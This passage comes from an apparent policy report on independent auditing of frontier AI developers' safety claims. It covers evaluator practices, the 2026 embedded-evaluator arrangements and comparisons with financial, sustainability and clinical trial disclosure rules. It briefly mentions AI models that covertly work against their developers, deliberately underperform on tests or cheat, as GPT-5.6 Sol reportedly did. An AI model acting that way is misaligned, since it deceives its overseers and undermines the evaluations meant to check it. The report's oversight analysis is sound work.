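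SecureBio, a member of the forum, has published how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and says so in its public reports if its access was insufficient. It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the result, and it discloses whether it was paid. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information. They can't remove a finding for being unfavourable, and SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

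SecureBio keeps a set of test questions that it shares with nobody, and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the questions it does share. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have been trained on them. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't train a model on the particular questions it failed.

These are SecureBio's own descriptions of its conduct, and no outsider appears to audit them. But a published rule gives others a definite standard to hold SecureBio to, as a safety framework does for a developer.

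To make such facts easy to find, Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025 that evaluations come with "audit cards" recording who did the evaluation, what it covered, the methods, the access and resources, how the evaluators protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Many evaluation reports omitted this information, including evaluators' conflicts of interest. An audit card for METR's gpt-oss review would have shown the 14-day limit and OpenAI's right of approval at a glance. METR disclosed both without one, but a less scrupulous evaluator might not have.

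### Proofs that reduce the need for trust

Technical methods could reduce how much readers have to trust evaluators. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't normally look into. A developer could load its model into one, and SecureBio could load its private questions. The chip would then release only the score and a signed record of the program it ran, so neither side would reveal its secrets to the other.

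A zero-knowledge proof does something similar with mathematics. The developer first publishes a digital fingerprint of the model and can then prove that the model with this fingerprint gave certain answers, without revealing the model.

Charnock and colleagues think both tools must become easier to use and more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at once, and users must trust the chip's manufacturer.

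Even a perfect proof would establish only that a particular program ran on a particular model and produced a certain result. It wouldn't show that the questions measured anything dangerous, that the testers drew out the model's full ability or that the model didn't deliberately underperform. No calculation can prove that managers listened to the safety team, either. Someone would also have to confirm that customers get the same model, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors do this using statistical signatures of the model's behaviour.

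### The commitments of autumn 2026

In September 2026 companies began to promise much deeper access. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On the 29th, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agreed to work with an independent external "auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and a company can satisfy this term by working only with an evaluator, who can test a model without checking the company's claims about it.

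Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. But better access for evaluators doesn't guarantee more information for the public, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's November study showed.

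OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Their own announcements and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe the work:

| Assessor | Time | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice |
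| Goodfire | Not stated | Analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Not stated | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitors |
| Transluce | Six weeks | Assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Apollo's access to OpenAI is more restricted than "embedded" suggests. It covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI decides whom to authorise. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unflattering.

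Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. In return, Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as an essential part of the deal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

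In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord and doesn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. The criticism of the access is fair, but the four assessments could reveal problems that no outsider could have found a year earlier. Apollo is also allowed to describe what it couldn't see, which will show how much the restrictions matter.

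State law is slowly making some outside checks compulsory. Illinois will require audits from 2028. California's registry of auditors should make it easier to find out who does this work, although being listed doesn't prove that an auditor is competent. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose evidence for them, and gives government bodies power to check the claims. The report concludes that California must strengthen the organisations that do the checking. Two contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

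The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is more critical in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It argues that without a firm requirement for outside verification, officials may be able to enforce the law only against fairly egregious violations. Both documents draw on the same earlier report to California's government, which found that "transparency alone is insufficient". Their arguments are compatible, since a state can have the power to check companies' claims but lack the experts to use it.

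### Objections to outside verification

An auditor paid by the company it assesses has a reason to please it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators lack a viable business model (reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

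Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. These rules would reduce auditors' conflicts of interest but not remove them. METR relies on donors, which keeps it independent of developers, but this arrangement would be hard to extend to a whole industry. A levy on developers, distributed by a public body, would probably be the best way to keep auditors' pay from depending on their findings.

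Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs calls Anthropic's arrangement with METR a real step, but objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

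The field is small enough that the same names recur. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, for example, contributed to AEF-1, to Brundage and colleagues' proposal and to the Carnegie report, and Transluce is now assessing OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialist subcontractors, an accreditation scheme could bring in new firms, and software could handle routine checks. Until such changes happen, a small team can still do useful work if it decides for itself which few important claims to check and tells readers what it left out.

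Auditors have no agreed criteria to audit against, and developers still write most of the rules that apply to them. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York's law on frontier AI, argues that companies judged by their own frameworks will write frameworks that are hard to violate. Brundage and colleagues agree that auditing can't work without meaningful standards, and they want auditors to use regulations and industry best practice as well as company policy.

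An auditor can check some claims without a standard for how safe is safe enough, such as whether a filter was running or whether a score came from the released version of a model. The auditor can also report when a framework is too vague for anyone to violate.

**Control over publication.** OpenAI's edit to the gpt-oss review was minor, but it shows that a company with a right of approval can shape what readers learn. Newer agreements limit this power. Companies couldn't veto METR's pilot risk assessment this year, and Apollo's terms forbid redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. A company can still withhold the evidence behind a finding, so readers may know that something is missing but not what it is. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, who could act on what the public can't see.

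Companies also influence what their staff will say. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two has written that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Auditors who depend on interviews would need a guarantee that employees can talk to them without risking their jobs.

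A weak audit may be worse than none if it persuades customers to stop asking questions. Krell describes this pattern in security work as "sampling error dressed up as assurance", because auditors find real problems wherever they have time to look and readers assume that the rest is fine. Assurance levels and expiry conditions address this problem, but only for readers who notice them. Far more people will see a headline that an outside group examined a model than will read the group's statement of what it couldn't check.

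Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a government-backed non-profit that could withdraw a careless firm's accreditation, as an equivalent body does for accountants in the United States. Without a body like this, the only check on a lenient auditor is its reputation, which may not suffer until after a serious failure.

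## What financial, sustainability and clinical trial disclosure rules suggest

American auditors got a supervisor only after a scandal. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts for years in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for its 2000 audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen had a strong reason not to object. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies and stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

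Disclosure rules in finance, sustainability reporting and medicine are much older than AI safety reports, and researchers have measured some of the rules' effects. Several AI proposals borrow from them.

### Financial reports

American financial disclosure rules have long required listed companies to file an audited annual report, shorter quarterly reports and notices of particular events. The notices are usually due within four business days of an event on a fixed list, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of the chief executive. The accounts follow common rules, so "revenue" means roughly the same thing at any two companies.

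Companies have to disclose what is material. In 1976 the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In 1988 it added that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its size. A 2% chance of losing $500 million could therefore matter as much as a certain loss of $10 million. By the same reasoning, a very small chance of an AI catastrophe would be material, but the test is hard to apply when nobody can estimate the chance.

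Other rules give executives a personal reason to get the numbers right. The chief executive and finance chief must certify each annual and quarterly report, and they can go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying a false one. Managers must also report on internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. At larger companies, the auditor gives its own opinion on these controls. Investors who lose money because of a false statement can sue.

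Economists disagreed for decades about whether compulsory disclosure helps investors. George Stigler in 1964 and George Benston in 1973 found little sign that the first American rules, from 1933 and 1934, had done so. In 2006 Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found a better test in a 1964 law that extended the rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the main exchanges. Between the law's proposal and the date it took effect, shareholders in the companies it affected most earned 11.5% to 22.1% more than shareholders in similar companies already under the rules. Shareholders evidently valued the change, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came at the expense of company insiders.

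The evidence on internal-control audits is mixed. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office found that companies exempt from the auditor's opinion on controls had to correct their published accounts more often than companies required to have one. The exempt companies were smaller, which may explain part of the difference. In a 2010 study, Peter Iliev addressed this problem by comparing companies just above and just below a size limit. He found that the control reports made companies' stated earnings more cautious, but cost enough to reduce the market value of small companies.

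Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had admitted the weakness while the accounts were wrong. In later work with Biyu Wu, they found that companies that had admitted a weakness were more likely to face lawsuits and lose their managers after a correction than those that had kept quiet. A similar disclosure rule for AI could therefore punish developers for being candid. A developer that reports a weak safeguard in good faith needs some protection, and one that hides the weakness should expect a heavier penalty.

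Signatures and audits can also fail. All five former finance chiefs of HealthSouth, an American hospital company, pleaded guilty to accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, in the first major trial over the certification rule. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 when €1.9 billion in its accounts turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years and had reportedly gone three years without asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money. The *Financial Times* had already published evidence of fraud, and the German regulator had responded by filing a criminal complaint against its journalists.

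Wirecard's auditors trusted documents that came through the company, much as METR had to trust many of Anthropic's answers about its sabotage report. AI evaluators would learn more if they could collect logs directly from the computers that run the models.

California's SB 53 already borrows from financial disclosure rules. It forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, similar to the notice of events in finance, but the reports go to the state rather than the public. Brundage and colleagues modelled their "auditor of auditors" on the American accounting board. The White House accord adds a voluntary promise of outside evaluation.

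Internal-control reports may be the most useful remaining part of financial disclosure to copy. Once a year, managers could state whether each safety test ran on the version of the model that customers received, whether the filters and monitors stayed on, and whether anyone was able to release a model without the required approval. Auditors could already check such statements.

Investor lawsuits would be harder to adapt to AI safety reports. Shareholders can show how much a false figure cost them because the share price falls when the truth comes out. The victim of a cyberattack would struggle to trace the loss to a false statement in a system card, so AI disclosure rules have to rely more on public enforcement.

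### Sustainability reports

Sustainability reporting was voluntary at first. The Global Reporting Initiative, a non-profit, published its first guidelines in 2000, and companies chose which parts to follow. A 2022 EU directive later made detailed reports compulsory for large companies, and in 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board issued two standards that countries can write into law.

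The international and European standards differ on what counts as material. The international standards use single materiality, which covers what matters to investors, while the EU uses double materiality, which also covers the company's effects on people and the environment. Suppose a factory takes water from a river and returns it polluted. A drought that could stop production is material under both tests. If the factory will probably never have to pay for the harm to people downstream, that harm is material only under the European test.

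AI safety reports mostly concern harm to others. The victims of an engineered pathogen would rarely be the developer's shareholders, who can't lose more than they invested, however many people die. A test based on what matters to investors would therefore give too little weight to the worst dangers. Both sides of the dispute over scope accept that developers should report harm to outsiders and disagree only about which harms. Partnership on AI's draft disclosure recommendations raise the same choice between a test based on investors' interests and one based on harm to outsiders.

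Sustainability rules also distinguish two levels of outside checking. For limited assurance, the checker mostly asks questions and looks for figures that seem wrong, then reports that nothing has come to its attention to suggest a serious error. For reasonable assurance, the checker tests much more of the evidence and gives a positive opinion that the report is right, as in a financial audit. Brundage and colleagues' levels for AI audits divide the same range into more steps.

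The EU planned to begin with limited assurance of sustainability reports and consider moving to reasonable assurance later. In December 2025 its negotiators agreed to drop the second step and to limit the reporting requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024 and stopped defending it in court a year later. These reversals suggest that AI rules that start loose might not be tightened later.

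Researchers have reached opposite conclusions on whether cleaner companies write fuller environmental reports. Dennis Patten found in 2002 that, among 131 American companies, those with worse toxic emissions disclosed more in their annual reports. In 2008 Peter Clarkson and colleagues scored 191 companies in heavily polluting industries and found that the cleaner ones disclosed more. The scoring probably explains part of the disagreement, because Clarkson's index gave most of its points to facts that a dirty company would find hard to imitate, such as measured emissions, and few to general statements of commitment. Mamirov and colleagues apply the same principle when they advise rewarding specific details in safety reports.

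Voluntarily reported figures can mislead even when every number is accurate. Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon studied electricity companies that joined a voluntary US register of greenhouse gas reductions. Because the companies could choose which projects to report, as a group they reported reductions while their total emissions rose. Companies that stayed out of the register cut their emissions over the same period.

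Requiring companies to publish figures has a better record. After Britain began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in 2013, Benedikt Downar and colleagues estimated that the affected companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European ones. Sorabh Tomar found that emissions fell by about 7.9% at American industrial sites after a federal rule required them to report, and thought this was partly because managers compared their sites with others.

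The most relevant evidence for AI comes from a study of mines. Since 2010, mine owners listed in the United States have had to include their safety records in their financial reports, although a government website already published the same records. Hans Christensen and colleagues found that violations and injuries at these mines fell by more than a tenth, with a small loss in productivity. Apparently it helped to put the information where investors and directors would see it. AI developers could put their most serious safety findings in the report their board signs.

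All these effects depend on a common unit, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide or injuries per hour worked. Without one, outside ratings diverge. Florian Berg and colleagues compared six firms that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings, against about 0.92 for credit ratings. More than half of the disagreement arose because the firms measured the same thing in different ways. The Dow Jones Sustainability Index ranked Volkswagen as the leading carmaker in September 2015, days before the public learned that it had cheated on emissions tests. AI safety raters have no better common unit than sustainability raters do.

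### Clinical trials

Clinical trial rules come closest to what many AI researchers want, because a trial report, like a dangerous-capability evaluation, presents a test by a party with an interest in the result. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* describes the two American deadlines. The organisation that runs a covered trial must register it on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and post summary results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the main outcome. International ethical guidance calls for earlier registration, before the trial starts.

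Registering a clinical trial fixes the outcomes that researchers will measure. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of appearing to show a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researchers can choose the main outcome afterwards, a useless drug will often look effective. An AI developer that runs ten tests and then decides which one counts has the same freedom, although it will usually want a low score.

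CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist for written reports of clinical trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest version, which has 30 items and a diagram showing how many patients remained at each stage. The changes were agreed through a three-round survey of 317 people and an expert meeting. Researchers must now state where readers can find the trial's protocol and statistical plan, and must report and explain any important change made after the trial began. CONSORT therefore allows researchers to change an outcome if they disclose it.

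### What Vioxx shows about selective reporting

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004, and doctors prescribed it to more than 80 million patients, according to Kravitz (2006) in *Author's Reply*. In 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in people with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial's main purpose was to see which drug caused fewer stomach problems, and Vioxx caused fewer.

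The paper also reported 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx, about 4.25 times the rate in the naproxen group, and suggested that naproxen protected the heart. In December 2005, the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, announced in *Expression of Concern* that the data they had received left out three more heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. Including these cases raises the ratio to 5.

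Merck replied that the three patients had their heart attacks after a cut-off date fixed in advance. But the editors later wrote that Merck had chosen this date shortly before the trial ended, and that it fell a month before the cut-off for stomach problems. The results for that last month therefore included the stomach problems Vioxx was supposed to prevent but not the heart attacks it was suspected of causing. At least two authors knew about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication.

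The missing cases changed the ratio only moderately, and the published figure was already alarming. Their omission mainly made it harder for readers to judge fairly the explanation that naproxen was protective. Merck gave the missing cases to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, before the paper came out, and the FDA posted a review with all 20 cases in February 2001. Merck withdrew the drug more than three years later, after another trial found that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke. *Educating Health Professionals about Drug and Device Promotion* cites an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

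The case shows how cut-off dates and publishing the same test in two places could also cause problems in AI reporting. A developer can stop counting at a convenient moment, for example by leaving out an incident that happened after it froze the draft of a system card. It may also give a regulator a fuller version than the public gets, as under the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Office would then have to notice when the public summary gives a different impression from the full report.

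### Did the trial rules work?

Clinical trial disclosure rules worked well where a company needed something from the regulator. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) covers trials supporting the approval of drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Of 101 trials from before the 2007 law that set the American disclosure deadlines, 64% were on the register and 10% had posted results there. All 41 trials under the law were registered and had posted results. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 never appeared in a journal and 7 appeared with a misleading interpretation. Of the 6 later trials without a positive result, all were published and 1 had a misleading interpretation, but six trials are too few to show much.

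Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large, publicly funded trials on heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, after registration became common. Registration probably stopped some researchers from choosing a flattering outcome after seeing the results, but ordinary treatment had also improved by then, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

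CONSORT's record is similar. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies covering 16,604 trials, which found that trial reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT covered 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than reports in journals that didn't. They add that nobody can prove CONSORT caused the difference, since careful journals may be more likely to endorse it.

Endorsing the CONSORT checklist doesn't guarantee that a journal follows it. For *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals endorsed the checklist. The researchers compared each article with the trial's protocol or its entry in a register and found problems in 58 of 67 trials. Authors correctly reported 76% of their main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without saying so.

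The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter. Some editors said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, although CONSORT requires all of them. The work took one to seven hours per trial, and Goldacre and colleagues know of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies they identified.

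*Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the register and the journal article in 74% of the large late-stage trials it examined.

### A deadline without fines

Overall compliance with the results deadline has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined the 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Of these, 63.8% had posted results, and 40.9% had done so on time. The median trial took 424 days to report results, about two months longer than the law allows. The on-time rate had not risen since July 2018.

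The odds of reporting on time were about 12 times higher for organisations with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest, after allowing for other differences. Companies reported on time more often than universities. Trials run by the US government, which made the rule, did worst, with 31.4% reported on time.

The law itself caused part of the delay. Congress passed it in 2007, but the rule that clarified which trials it covered took effect only in 2017. Until then, researchers disagreed about which trials had to report, and critics couldn't be certain who was breaking the law.

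The law was barely enforced at the time, though it allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fine or other enforcement. The FDA told them it aimed for voluntary compliance. By 2026 the uncollected total had passed $120 billion, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an Undark article reprinted by The Good Men Project.

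FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties lists no fine for any of the eight. In October 2026, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

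In March 2026 the FDA messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers whose trials seemed to have unreported results. According to the campaign group TranspariMED, this would be the first time the FDA had contacted most of them about the duty to report. The agency's analysis found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law. DeVito and colleagues' study found 36.2%, but the two counts used different methods, so the lower figure may not reflect a real improvement. DeVito told Undark that simple messages might be enough to increase reporting, but he worried that this would be a one-off.

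*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that even for studies linked to new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, the average time to post results exceeded the one-year limit.

### What AI can borrow from trials

With a public register of frontier models, outsiders could count the missing safety reports. DeVito and colleagues could calculate that 36.2% of due trials had no reported results only because each trial had a register entry and a date to count from. SemiAnalysis had no such list when it counted Chinese companies' safety disclosures, so it had to decide for itself what qualified as a release. If developers registered each frontier model when staff first used it, anyone could see which reports were overdue without learning anything sensitive about the model.

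Registering the test plan is the idea that AI proposals have borrowed most directly. In STREAM, for example, a fictional developer files its threshold with an outside party before testing. But if a plan stays private, as OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss did, outsiders can't tell whether the company changed it after seeing the results. Trial registers keep the old versions of each entry, which let Goldacre and colleagues identify the original outcomes.

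Like trial researchers, people who test AI models sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, for instance when a model cheats as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did. They could use CONSORT's solution, reporting the result under the planned rule and then explaining the new one. Goldacre and colleagues did this when they added two outcomes during their own study and declared them.

AI developers lack the strongest incentive for disclosure in medicine, which is the need for a regulator's permission to sell a drug. Companies posted results for every approved drug in Zou and colleagues' later sample. No American regulator has to approve a frontier model before its release. Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposal for NeurIPS would use the promise of publication as a substitute, but COMPare shows that prestigious journals may not enforce rules they have endorsed.

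### Why AI is different

AI safety reports have no agreed unit of risk. Financial accounts use money, environmental reports can use tonnes, and clinical trials count deaths or heart attacks, but safety reports give scores on tests whose relation to real harm is uncertain. Even METR's time horizon, one of the better attempts at a common measure, gave no stable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rules for AI can still require counts that don't depend on a unit of risk, such as the number of attempts, incidents and hours of testing, and can require the same scoring rule from one report to the next.

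A drug stays the same while researchers study it, but an AI product may change, so results reported after a 12-month delay would often describe a model that nobody uses any more. The financial rule requiring notice of events within four business days is a better guide to timing. CONSORT was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025, which is far too slow for AI tests that may be obsolete in a year.

Economists could measure the effects of financial and environmental disclosure rules because the rules covered hundreds or thousands of companies. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so nobody will be able to estimate the effect of a reporting rule with much confidence. Enforcement should be easier, though. The FDA needed an automated mailing to reach everyone who might be in breach of the clinical trial rules, while a regulator could call each frontier developer directly. Frontier developers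 also resemble the large, experienced organisations that complied best with the trial rules. But a regulator that depends on so few companies for its expertise may hesitate to fine them.

Part of a biological test plan could help someone kill people. Published financial accounts and trial registrations are unlikely to do that, though accounts may help a competitor and the trial register withholds a little commercially confidential information. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its plan before testing and give the plan itself to a government institute. Anyone who later saw the plan could confirm that the company hadn't altered it. The fingerprint would reveal nothing to an attacker, but the public would have to trust the institute's view of whether the plan was any good.

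The table compares the main features of the American financial and trial rules and the EU's sustainability rules with current practice for frontier AI.

| Feature | Financial reports (US) | Sustainability reports (EU) | Clinical trials (US) | Frontier AI safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | Common accounting rules and standard filings | Detailed standards | Standard fields in the register, CONSORT for journal articles | None; California and the EU's Code list topics |
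| Deadline | Yearly and quarterly, usually four business days for listed events | Yearly | 12 months after the last data on the main outcome | At release; 15 days for critical incidents in California |
| Prior registration | None | None | Within 21 days of the first patient | None required; some plans kept inside the company |
| Liability | Prison for wilful false certification, lawsuits by investors | Depends on national law | Fines of more than $10,000 a day per trial | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
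| Auditor | Compulsory, with its own supervisor | Compulsory, at the limited level | None for the register, though staff check entries | Mostly voluntary; Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
| Enforcement | Regulator, prosecutors and private lawsuits | National authorities | A few formal notices and no fines by mid-2026 | California's attorney general; the EU's AI Office since August 2026 |
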